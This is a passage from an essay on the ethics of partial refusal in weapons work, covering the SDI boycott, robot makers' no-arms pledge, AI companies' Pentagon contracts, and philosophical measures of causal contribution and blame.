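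The pledge may have had more effect in Washington. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, said in the autumn of 1985 that only a few diehards still opposed the programme. A year later he was disappointed, and said that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact". Congress then tried to cut $2 billion from Reagan's SDI budget for 1988. A congressional aide told Nadis he couldn't say how much of the change in mood was due to the boycott. Critics had other evidence by then, including an American Physical Society study which found that it would take at least ten years of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. Nadis was also writing for an antiwar magazine and had reason to look for success. Still, it seems plausible that the signatures worked as expert testimony even though they failed to deprive SDI of labour.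 *Discursive Choices*, a study of the campaign as a social movement, similarly stresses how the boycott's members crossed the boundary between science and politics.

There is also some direct evidence that one refusal led to others. In September 1987 campaigners began circulating a pledge against research on biological and chemical weapons, and several hundred people signed within two months. One organizer said the success of the SDI boycott had inspired the pledge. Scientists in government and industrial laboratories faced a harder choice, because promising not to work on SDI could have meant resigning. In a milder letter, more than 2,100 of them asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research, which let them object without pledging to refuse the work.

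Refusals can also spread through pressure, which some opponents of SDI disliked. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the government's funding decisions also put political pressure on universities. He had a point, but it does not help a junior researcher who feels pressure from both sides.

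### The robot makers' pledge

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots (Fortune, 2022). The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. People had been posting videos of weapons they had attached to commercial robots. Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive, said in a statement quoted by The Robot Report that the public needed to know it could trust the technology.

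ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* covers a little more than the final step of arming the robots. The companies also promised not to help others arm them, and to review customers' intended uses "when possible". But they kept developing and selling the robots, and said they did not take issue with existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

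Less than a year later, US Marines and the Office of Naval Research fired an anti-tank rocket from a four-legged robot in California. Bray (2023) gives the official account in *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center*. The robot was apparently a Unitree Go1, according to Air Force Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023). Vice's *US Marines Strapped a Rocket Launcher to a Robot Dog* reports that anyone could buy one on Amazon for about $5,000. The Marines propped the robot between sandbags with the launcher strapped to its back. One of them stressed that the robot was a test platform, not something the Marines would issue to troops.

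Chinese forces have gone further. In May 2024 state television showed robot dogs in a joint exercise with Cambodia. The research firm Kharon identifies them as Unitree's B1 model and quotes a soldier who told the broadcaster that the machine could replace people in reconnaissance and strikes. Militarnyi's *Chinese Military Tested Robotic Dogs in an Offensive* (2025) describes a rifle-armed robot dog in that exercise and another in an assault drill the following year. Shane (2024), in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, reported that American lawmakers wanted their military to study the threat. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reports that an armed version of a newer Unitree model, the AS2-W, had appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia by the summer of 2026.

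ThreatBeat's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies Into Military Suppliers* quotes Unitree's August 2025 claim that it had always been a civilian robotics company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. If this is true, Unitree kept its promise not to arm its robots, and soldiers got armed Unitree robots anyway. It is harder to tell whether the company kept its other promises. A seller can't learn much about the plans of someone who orders a robot online, and Kharon quotes an analyst saying that Chinese law would stop Unitree from disclosing what it knew about military use.

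Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Unitree based its most successful designs on innovations that the American military had helped to produce. Congress is now worried about the resulting machines.

Neither pledge stopped what it was aimed at. The physicists withheld their own work, so a signatory who turned down a grant had kept the promise even if another university took the money. The robot makers refused to attach weapons, but a buyer could do that with straps and a launcher, so their pledge protected the public only if their customers also kept to it. It was also a much weaker protest, because the robot makers took care not to condemn the defence technologies that governments already had, while the physicists condemned the programme itself.

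The robot makers could reply that they mainly wanted to discourage amateurs, and none of these military exercises shows that they failed at that. They also persuaded a Chinese competitor to sign, which would have been much harder if signing had meant giving up sales. A pledge with few requirements may recruit more companies than a demanding one, but a company can sign it and carry on almost exactly as before.

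### Researchers as implicated subjects

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, want AI researchers to think about weapons without first asking who is guilty. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject" from the literary scholar Michael Rothberg. Implicated subjects contribute to a system that produces harm, or inherit or enjoy its benefits, but they do not control the system or directly cause the harm.

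Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that AI researchers fit this description. The Pentagon has funded the field since the 1960s, large technology companies connect it to armies and arms manufacturers, and researchers gain grants, salaries and status from this. They argue that calling the work "basic" does not put it outside the system, citing a study by David Widder and colleagues of Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023. The study concluded that the basic research label gives scientists moral shelter while enlisting them in a military agenda. Some solicitations for basic research favoured proposals that would build long-term relationships with the department or train students for the defence workforce.

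Search and rescue can serve as a similar excuse. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (2026) criticizes robotics researchers who justify their work by its use in rescues, when the search technology may work just as well for finding people to attack. A laboratory that advertised its sensor's use in clearing minefields while selling it for munitions would be open to the same criticism.

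Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia propose "long-distance solidarity" with the people the weapons harm, instead of guilt. They want researchers to admit their part in the system and use whatever influence their position gives them to change it, preferably together. Researchers can turn down military money, join unions and campaigns, or take part in strikes and whistleblowing, as employees have done in disputes over their companies' military AI contracts. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say those who cannot avoid military money should critically examine how their work serves military aims and look for collective ways to sabotage those aims. They don't prescribe the same actions for everyone, because a tenured professor can risk more than an international student.

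This makes partial refusal easier to defend as a first step than as a final position. A junior engineer at the sensor laboratory might be able to refuse little beyond the fitting, but the directors could do much more, because they decide whom the laboratory sells to.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge that their training is mostly technical and that they may have blind spots about people in less privileged positions. A larger problem is that their account implicates nearly everyone in AI research, from someone who publishes an image-recognition method to someone who sells a targeting sensor to an arms manufacturer. Because they set blame aside, they offer no way to say how much more responsible the seller is. Their evidence about grant solicitations shows what the Pentagon wanted from the research, but not whether any given project improved a weapon.

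They openly start from the belief that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm. A reader who shares that belief can still ask what solidarity requires when the people under attack are asking for weapons to defend themselves.

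## The view that refusing can itself be a mistake

Suppose the sensor laboratory's customer supplies the army of a small country that a larger neighbour has just invaded. The munition destroys the invader's tanks, and the army takes care to spare civilians. If the laboratory's staff still refuse to fit the sensor, it is hard to say what they would have been complicit in by fitting it, since complicity requires a wrong by someone else to contribute to and, as far as anyone can tell, there is none here.

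Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, argues that such cases justify having an arms trade. People have a right not to be attacked, states have a duty to protect that right, and in any realistic world they need weapons to do it. A state that can't make good weapons has to buy them, so somebody must be allowed to sell them. Christensen excludes sales of weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as land mines and nerve gas, and sales to buyers that oppress their own people or attack others. In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), Christensen allows that even these buyers can be victims of unjust aggression, and that arming them may sometimes protect innocent people.

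This is especially awkward for partial refusal. If arming this army is justified, the staff gain nothing morally by leaving someone else to fit the sensor to the weapon, and if it isn't, they shouldn't be selling the sensor. Partial refusal makes more sense when the staff object only to the last step, for instance because the weapon would be legitimate but doesn't yet work reliably.

A needless refusal isn't always wrong, though. Most people never help to make weapons, and nobody accuses them of abandoning their country. Christensen imagines a wealthy mother in a safe neighbourhood who could hire a guard to patrol outside her house. She has no duty to hire one, because her child has a right to adequate security, not to as much as money can buy. By the same reasoning, a laboratory wrongs nobody if it declines to make a well-defended country slightly safer. Refusing is much harder to defend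 if the country is losing and only the laboratory's staff know how to fit the sensor properly.

### Galliott and Forge on autonomous weapons

Jai Galliott, who works on defence ethics at the University of New South Wales, thinks that withdrawing from weapons work can be wrong even when there is no invasion. *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) discusses weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Galliott and Forge agree that designers are responsible for some of the uses they intend or could reasonably foresee. Forge concludes that designers should leave the work, while Galliott thinks they should stay and design carefully.

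Galliott borrows the idea that "can implies ought", meaning that the more power and expertise people have, the more they are obliged to act when problems arise. Arms companies are well placed to anticipate how a learning system might go wrong. If they withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take over, and correcting its mistakes afterwards will be costly. A careful designer might make a weapon that aborts a strike when it detects a Red Cross symbol, or that is programmed to treat the locations of hospitals and schools as off limits. Galliott thinks a blanket ban would sacrifice these benefits and deprive armies of a defence against other autonomous weapons. But he wants responsible manufacturers to let engineers turn down particular projects.

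Forge replies that supplying weapons is very different from supplying designs. He thinks the Soviet factories that built T-34 tanks to fight the Germans were justified. But Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design against the East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. The German killing squads that shot at least a million people in the Soviet Union carried a Mauser carbine designed in 1898. Forge doesn't hold Paul Mauser responsible for those massacres, but he objects to creating the design at all, since nobody can foresee its later uses.

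He also says explicitly that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, the premise his general argument needed. But most people would blame someone who watched a child drown in shallow water. Galliott goes too far in the other direction. He suggests that designers can be wrong to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned and requires of them, and that politicians are responsible if the public doesn't support the weapon. But the public can support an unjust war, and Galliott himself holds designers responsible for what they could foresee.

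Once the sensor laboratory's design is settled, fitting sensors for the invaded army is rather like working in a factory that made T-34 tanks. By Forge's standard, the staff have refused work that is easier to defend than the research they supplied.

### Substitution intervention

If Galliott is right to worry about less reputable manufacturers, supplying a weapon might be better than refusing even when the buyer is in the wrong. Christensen examines this idea in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*. A substitution intervention replaces one element of a conflict, such as weapons, troops or outside influence, with another. Christensen's main example is British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition bombed markets, schools and hospitals. British politicians said the sales gave Britain influence, and that Britain used it to encourage the Saudis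 to obey humanitarian law.

This goes further than the inconsequence argument, because it says that the victims are better off with Britain as the supplier. Christensen thinks such an argument can succeed. In his example, a terrorist is running towards a crowded market. Anne and Ben can't shoot him, but either could throw a gun to Chris, who can. Both guns are so inaccurate that shooting would do bystanders more harm than the good it would achieve could justify, but Anne's is the more accurate. She has good reason to believe that:

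- Ben will throw his gun if she doesn't throw hers, but not if she does;
- Chris will shoot with whichever gun he gets;
- throwing her gun will do less harm in the long run than shooting Chris or Ben.

Anne throws her gun to reduce the harm, and Christensen thinks she probably acts permissibly. The bystanders would have been in danger from Ben's gun anyway, which helps her case.

Britain knows much less than Anne. If it stopped selling, the country that replaced it might put less pressure on the Saudis, or more. Christensen places the burden of proof on Britain, because arming a regime that is fighting unjustly is presumed to be wrong. Britain must at least show that it hasn't run too large a risk of making matters worse.

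British pressure also has to make up for the harm Britain's own involvement causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another supplier's pressure would have spared 20 civilians, and that cheaper British weapons lead to 30 extra deaths. British pressure must then spare more than 50 civilians before Yemenis are better off. Christensen also counts harms besides those caused by lower prices. The sales probably breach the Arms Trade Treaty and weaken it, and they show the Saudis that brutality won't lose them much business. Britain also gives up the chance to persuade other exporters to stop, or to block their sales. For example, when Germany halted its exports, British politicians complained that BAE Systems couldn't deliver the Eurofighter Typhoon, which companies in four countries make together.

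Even a net benefit might not be enough to justify the sales. Influence gives Britain more power to rescue people, so Christensen thinks it must keep using that influence until the sacrifice becomes unreasonable. He concludes that the British sales fail this test because the Saudis kept fighting viciously, which suggests that Britain either had no real influence or wasted it. This is a little quick, because the war could have been even worse without British pressure. But if the burden of proof is on the seller, Britain needs evidence that it would have been. Christensen leaves open whether other substitution interventions could be justified.

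The laboratory might have a better case than Britain, because it could improve the munition instead of relying on the buyer's restraint. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers would fit the sensor carelessly, so that it mistook buses for armoured vehicles more often. If the laboratory's staff did the fitting themselves, they would resemble Anne. If they sell the sensor but refuse to fit it, they contribute to the munition and give up their best chance to prevent those mistakes. However, a more accurate munition could also help an unjust army to win. Christensen makes the same point about fighters who use home-made catapults. Giving them modern artillery may mean that fewer bystanders are killed, but it also makes the fighters more effective.

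### Keeping limits on a weapon from inside

AI companies that work with the Pentagon have tried to keep limits on what it does with their models. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each to build military prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract documents show the Pentagon expected the companies to influence how it used their technology.

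Anthropic later refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too (Amodei, 2026). He objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. The refusal was partial, because his objection applied only to using the models in such weapons, and the research would help to remove that objection. Someone who objects to autonomous killing as such would see Anthropic as offering to supply the research that these weapons need.

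OpenAI reached its own agreement the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes several safeguards: the company runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself. The contract's wording is weaker than these technical limits, because it rules out using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, even if they change later.

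Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Pentagon contract document asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause when the company objected. A government lawyer told Biddle's outlet that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. If OpenAI's account is right, staying involved let it get a clause removed that a more compliant supplier might have accepted.

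Anthropic lost its place as a military supplier because it insisted on its limits. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and an appeals court upheld that decision 2–1 in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation. Even before it lost that place, the company claimed influence only over the terms of supply, and it has said that operational decisions belong to the military.

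The argument that a supplier can influence the customer is in tension with the argument that someone worse would replace it. A customer with another supplier ready has little reason to accept limits. If there is no replacement, refusing could delay the weapon, and the supplier can't say that someone worse would take over. The two arguments work together best when a replacement exists but switching would mean delays or lower quality, so that accepting modest limits is easier for the customer.

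### What involvement did to Hans Bethe

People who join a project to restrain it may end up advancing it. The physicist Hans Bethe led the wartime calculations on the explosive properties of the first atomic bombs, and later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Garwin and von Hippel, in *In Memoriam*, quote his 1950 argument that a war fought with such weapons would destroy the liberties and values at stake. He nevertheless returned to Los Alamos as a consultant after the Korean War began, mainly to prove that the bomb would not work, according to a biography from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

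In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make the hydrogen bomb work. Bethe's original reason for joining no longer applied, but he stayed and led the theoretical programme. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work and that he had hoped to be "a force for disarmament" at Los Alamos. He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

Bethe did become an influential advocate of arms control. In 1957 he prompted the government to study whether it could verify a nuclear test ban, and in 1968 he and Garwin published an article that helped to turn Congress against a missile defence system. Garwin is not a neutral judge of that article, but its influence seems real. It is less clear that Bethe needed to work on the hydrogen bomb to have this influence. He already had great standing from his wartime work, and he made the case against missile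 defence in a public magazine. His work on the bomb seems to have changed his actions more than his beliefs, and in 1995 he called on scientists everywhere to stop working on nuclear weapons.

### Not knowing which war a design will serve

Both the supplier and the refuser are guessing about future wars. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen compares sending troops, jets, or guns to help rebels who are fighting a just war. If the rebels start killing civilians, a state can recall its troops or jets but can't get its guns back. A supplier of research can't get it back either.

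The same uncertainty is also a reason not to refuse, since a design that stays in use can later arm defenders. Engineers who wait for a just war before designing weapons may also start too late. The Soviet Union had T-34s to use against the Germans because engineers had designed the tank before the invasion.

A rough estimate of how a weapon will be used may not settle whether to supply the research behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor would save 300 people if the munition served a just defence and kill 200 if it served an unjust attack, and let *p* be the probability of the just defence. If the staff simply count lives, supplying is better when 300*p* > 200(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.4. If they treat a death they help to cause as twice as bad as one they fail to prevent, supplying is better when 300*p* > 400(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.57. Staff who can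 say only that *p* lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 can't tell whether supplying is better under either rule. Forge would tell them to abstain, and Galliott would probably tell them to build in safeguards and go ahead, but neither answer follows from the uncertainty itself.

When the manufacturer asks the staff to fit the sensor, they can find out which army has ordered the munition, whom it is fighting and how it has behaved. They can't do that for a general improvement that armies may still be using in thirty years. Staff who refuse to fit the sensor but continue the general research are therefore turning down the work whose consequences are easier to foresee.

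## Whether responsibility shrinks along the chain

The five views differ first on whether responsibility shrinks with distance from the weapon. People who draw the line at the final weaponization step tend to assume that a contribution counts for less when other people act after it. Those who regard supplying the research as participation think it counts for about as much, or that distance is the wrong thing to look at. Both sides mostly rely on intuition. A few philosophers and computer scientists have tried to measure how much each cause contributes, and their measures don't automatically assign the largest share to whoever acts last.

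### Counting the events in between

In 2009 the legal philosopher Michael Moore argued that causation weakens in proportion to the number of events it passes through. This claim helps the sensor laboratory more than any other. The laboratory's research reaches the victims through the fitting by the manufacturer's engineers, a government's purchase, a commander's order and a soldier's shot. The fitting passes through only the last three, so if Moore is right, the engineers are a stronger cause of the killing than the laboratory's staff.

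Beebee and Kaiserman reply that nobody has a consistent way to count the events. A newspaper report might describe the fitting as one event, while the engineers could list several hundred. Moore gives no unit that would make the counts comparable.

They also doubt that a count would give the right answers. In one of their cases, a man lights the fuse of a bomb under someone's house, and the fuse burns so slowly that the bomb kills the victim days later. In the other, most of the fuse is flame-resistant and it goes out almost at once, but seconds later lightning strikes the bomb and sets it off, killing the victim. Lighting the fuse seems to have contributed much more to the first death, although that death took far longer. The lit fuse was very likely to kill the victim in the first case, while the second death depended on a freak coincidence.

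Moore later said that the number of events is only a stand-in for the effect of other causes, which join in at each stage, so that an early cause usually has a smaller part in the result. If the dryness of a match was 20% of the cause of its lighting, the lighting 40% of the cause of someone's dropping it, the drop 40% of the cause of its landing in a beaker, and the landing 50% of the cause of an explosion, then the dryness was 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.016, or 1.6%, of the cause of the explosion. Beebee and Kaiserman allow that this may be correct, but it needs a theory of where the 20% comes from, and Moore admits that he doesn't have one.

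Multiplying the causal shares along the chain would help the laboratory less than it seems to. The research and the fitting both go into the munition, so every later step reduces their shares in the same proportion. If the research were 60% of the cause of the munition, the fitting 40%, and the munition 10% of the cause of the killing, the research would be 6% of the cause of the killing and the fitting 4%. Both shares would be small, but the research would still have the larger one.

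### A formula for shares

Beebee and Kaiserman offer the theory that Moore lacks. On their account, several events together cause an effect if they were jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and none was redundant. For example, a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm because the drink and the rain were enough together, though neither would have been enough alone.

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, compares causing an effect to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around a trunk, they surround it together, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributed more, because she came closer to surrounding it alone. In the same way, one of two joint causes doesn't cause an effect more than the other, but it contributes more if it came closer to being sufficient by itself.

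To measure this, let *y* be the effect, *x₁* to *xₙ* the causes, and *b* the background conditions, such as the state of the road. P(*y* | *xᵢ* and *b*) is the probability of the effect given cause *i* and the background, without assuming that the other causes occur. Then

degree of contribution of cause *i* = P(*y* | *xᵢ* and *b*) ÷ [P(*y* | *x₁* and *b*) + … + P(*y* | *xₙ* and *b*)]

If the driver was so drunk that almost any distraction would have made him crash, the probability of a crash might be 0.9 given the drink and 0.2 given the rain. Each probability is divided by their total, 1.1, so that the shares add up to 1. The drink then contributed about 0.82 and the rain about 0.18.

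To apply the formula to the sensor laboratory with invented numbers, suppose that many firms are able and willing to fit the sensor to a munition, but good enough sensors are scarce. The probability that someone builds the munition is 0.9 given the research, and 0.3 given only that the manufacturer has engineers ready to fit the sensor. The research contributes 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the research is freely available and few firms know how to fit the sensor, the two probabilities are swapped and the research contributes 0.25.

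| Circumstances | Probability of the munition, given the research | Probability of the munition, given willing engineers | Share of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms can do the fitting, few can supply the research | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Few firms can do the fitting, many can supply the research | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Many firms can do either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Beebee and Kaiserman don't say so, but their formula implies that the easier it is for others to take the last step, the larger the share of whoever supplied the research. If the laboratory also did the fitting, its two contributions would add up to 1 in every row. Refusing the fitting reduces its share by 0.25 in the first row and 0.75 in the second. So critics who say that a refusal achieves little because someone else will finish the weapon may be right about the laboratory's contribution as well as about the outcome.

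In the third row, a rival supplier lowers the laboratory's share from 0.75 to 0.5. Even if a rival were practically certain to supply an equivalent sensor, the share would fall only to about 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47. Under the inconsequence argument, a certain replacement excuses the seller entirely, whereas this formula would still leave the laboratory with nearly half of the contribution.

Cécile Fabre thought that tightening screws on a tank engine contributes too little to make someone liable to attack, while driving a truckload of munitions to the troops might contribute enough. Beebee and Kaiserman object that the size of a contribution depends on who else could have done the job. If anyone could have tightened the screw and several people would have checked it, the contribution is tiny. If only one specialist could have tightened it, and that specialist noticed by luck that it was loose,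 the contribution may be very large. A truck driver with plenty of willing substitutes probably contributes little. So there is also no general answer to whether research contributes more than fitting parts.

When the munition needs both contributions, the formula compares how rare they are. In the table's first row, a willing integrator is available nine times out of ten and the research only three times out of ten, so the research gets three times the share. People seem to judge causes in a similar way. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) describes experiments in which a player wins a prize only by both rolling a six and tossing heads. Participants rated the six as more of a cause than the heads. The formula ranks them the same way, since the probability of winning is 1/2 given the six and 1/6 given the heads, which makes their shares 0.75 and 0.25.

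The calculation depends on describing the second cause as the engineers' readiness to fit the sensor. If the second cause were the finished fitting, it would make the munition certain by itself, since nobody can fit a sensor that doesn't exist. The fitting would then be the only member of its own set of causes and get a share of 1. The formula seems to suit causes that combine, like drink and rain, better than causes that lead to one another, and much of the dispute about partial refusal concerns the second kind.

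### Several suppliers, each sufficient alone

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern start from elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter was decisive, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote contributed to the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore find the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before a given cause became decisive. The cause's degree of responsibility is then 1/(*k* + 1).

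In the 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice settled the result, so *k* is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If three suppliers each deliver enough sensors for the whole order, the laboratory's delivery would be decisive only if the other two had not delivered, so *k* is 2 and each supplier has a degree of 1/3.

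Kaiserman's theory gives a very different result for the three suppliers. If the manufacturer's readiness to build counts as background, each delivery was sufficient by itself. The munition therefore had three separate sets of causes, each containing one delivery, and each supplier's contribution, measured within its own set, was 1.

He also works through a less tidy case, in which a committee of four votes unanimously to keep some old equipment that later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the others have one each, so a decision needs three of the five votes. No member could have changed the result alone. But the chair and any one colleague had enough votes, and so did the three colleagues without the chair. If each member was equally likely to vote either way, the probability of the injury is 0.875 given that the chair votes to keep the equipment, and 0.625 given that a particular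 colleague does. In each pair, the chair contributed about 0.58 and the colleague 0.42. In the group of three, each contributed 1/3. Like Kutz's theory of the Dresden airmen, this approach counts people as contributors to a harm that none of them could have prevented alone, but it does so without referring to their intentions.

The two measures also disagree when every contribution is necessary. If nobody else could supply the research or do the fitting, the laboratory and the manufacturer are both decisive, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a responsibility of 1. Beebee and Kaiserman's formula would still divide the contribution between them, perhaps unequally. The measures disagree partly because they serve different purposes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that Chockler and Halpern's numbers are for comparing one case with another.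 They are not shares of a total, and in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is harder to assign when a rival stands ready but never delivers. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, but 1/2 if it assumes his aim is perfect. A laboratory with a rival in reserve could similarly get 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows for the rival failing to deliver.

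Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, think that Chockler and Halpern's approach gives the wrong result when more wrongdoers join in. If a fourth company delivers enough sensors for the whole order, the laboratory's degree of responsibility drops from 1/3 to 1/4, although its staff have done the same things as before. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs quote the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's comment, "Just invite a few more friends to participate", on this way of escaping responsibility.

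Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs base their second objection on a case in which two companies dump chemicals in a river. It takes ten units to wipe out a species of fish, and one company dumps nine units while the other dumps one. Each company's waste was necessary, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both companies a score of 1, but most people would hold the company that dumped nine units more responsible. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs conclude that a measure of contribution relevant to responsibility should depend on how close a cause came to being sufficient, as Beebee and Kaiserman's does.

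Some ordinary judgments do suggest that responsibility shrinks when more people contribute. According to Illari and colleagues, when a cooking team needs only one high score and three members achieve one, people rate each of the three as less of a cause than a single high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts these ratings closely. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest another explanation for such intuitions. If a thousand companies pollute a river, polluting comes to seem normal and it is harder for any one company to be the exception. That might excuse each company a little without making its contribution smaller. This explanation seems plausible for the polluters but less so for the cooks, because they did nothing that needs excusing.

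The objection about inviting friends seems decisive against using *k* to assign blame to suppliers. If three companies each knowingly arm a murderous army, each has done the victims more than a third of a wrong. But *k* is still useful to a laboratory planning a refusal, because it is the number of other suppliers that would have to refuse before the laboratory's own refusal decided the outcome.

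### Whether blame follows contribution

This helps to decide how much to blame the laboratory only if blame depends on degree of contribution. Kaiserman takes a similar view of compensation. He thinks a court should hold a defendant liable for a loss only to the degree that the defendant's wrongdoing contributed to it. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold that responsibility is proportionate to contribution when all else is equal, including what the agents knew and what alternatives they had. Beebee and Kaiserman take no position on whether degree of contribution affects who may be attacked in war, and Victor Tadros denies that it does. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their account. They say that President Truman was plainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging him morally would also require knowing what else he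 could have done.

Extending the calculation from the munition to the killing shows how much contribution and blame can differ. As in the table's first row, the research is available with probability 0.3 and a willing integrator with probability 0.9. The third cause is the army's order to attack people it has no right to kill. The calculation assumes that the three causes are independent and that the killing needs all of them. If the probability of such an order is 0.1, the probability of the killing is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 given the research, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 given the integrator, and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 given the order. Each cause's share is its result divided by the total, 0.39. The second column repeats the calculation for an army so brutal that the probability of the order is 0.9.

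| Cause of the killing | Share if the army seldom gives such orders | Share if it usually does |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's research | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| The manufacturer's engineers | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| The army's order | 0.69 | 0.2 |

It seems right that the laboratory is more responsible if it helps to arm an army that could be expected to commit crimes. But the army's share of its own crime has dropped from 0.69 to 0.2 only because the crime was so likely, and nobody would accept that as a measure of its guilt. Kaiserman could perhaps avoid this result, because in his version the context determines which possibilities count. One might then treat a criminal order as a departure from what the laboratory was entitled to expect, however often the army gave such orders. But the number would then depend on a prior judgment about what people are entitled to expect of one another, which is much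 of what the two sides disagree about.

Some philosophers think that causal contributions don't have sizes. Carolina Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that if they did, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, and these would conflict. One of her examples, as Illari and colleagues describe it, involves two assassins who fire at the same moment. In one version either bullet is enough to kill the victim, and in the other it takes both. Each assassin's shot comes closer to being sufficient for the death in the first version and closer to being necessary for it in the second. Sartorio sees no general way to decide whether sufficiency or necessity counts for more.

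Helen Beebee has since come to a similar view. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. They see no sensible answer to who contributed most overall. If the co-authors want to know whom to thank for the idea and who should do the revisions, they can look directly at the ideas and the hours. Calculating a "degree of causation" from these facts first would add nothing.

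They also argue that no formula could combine the different respects into one ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings into one can meet four modest conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings.
- If one item comes ahead of another in every respect, it comes ahead overall.
- The order of two items doesn't depend on where a third one stands.
- No single respect always decides the result.

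Arrow developed his theorem for voters' preferences, but Baron and colleagues apply it to necessity, sufficiency and other respects in which one cause can rank above another. Someone might object that the theorem would also rule out overall rankings of responsibility. Baron and colleagues reply that people don't generally combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into a single verdict. This reply is slightly at odds with their own premise that whoever is most responsible overall should get the heavier punishment.

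Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation against this criticism. A doctor treating an illness with a dozen contributing causes needs to know which contributed most, and can act on a rough answer even if researchers disagree about the best measure. But they agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

The advice to weigh the facts directly, without first reducing them to one number, works well for the laboratory. Its research was hard to replace, its method will outlast the munition, and its staff knew the buyer's plans. The fitting came later, with fewer decisions left before the attack. Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame, however, multiplies by contribution, so anyone who uses it needs such a number and has to take a side in this dispute.

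### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

The probabilities in Beebee and Kaiserman's formula are objective, meaning that they describe how likely the munition was in the circumstances, whatever anybody believed. Beebee and Kaiserman stress that contributions depend on details outside the contributor's act, such as the presence of back-ups. In their longer paper they concede that one may wonder how anybody could calculate the figures in an actual war, but say they were supplying a theory, not an instruction manual.

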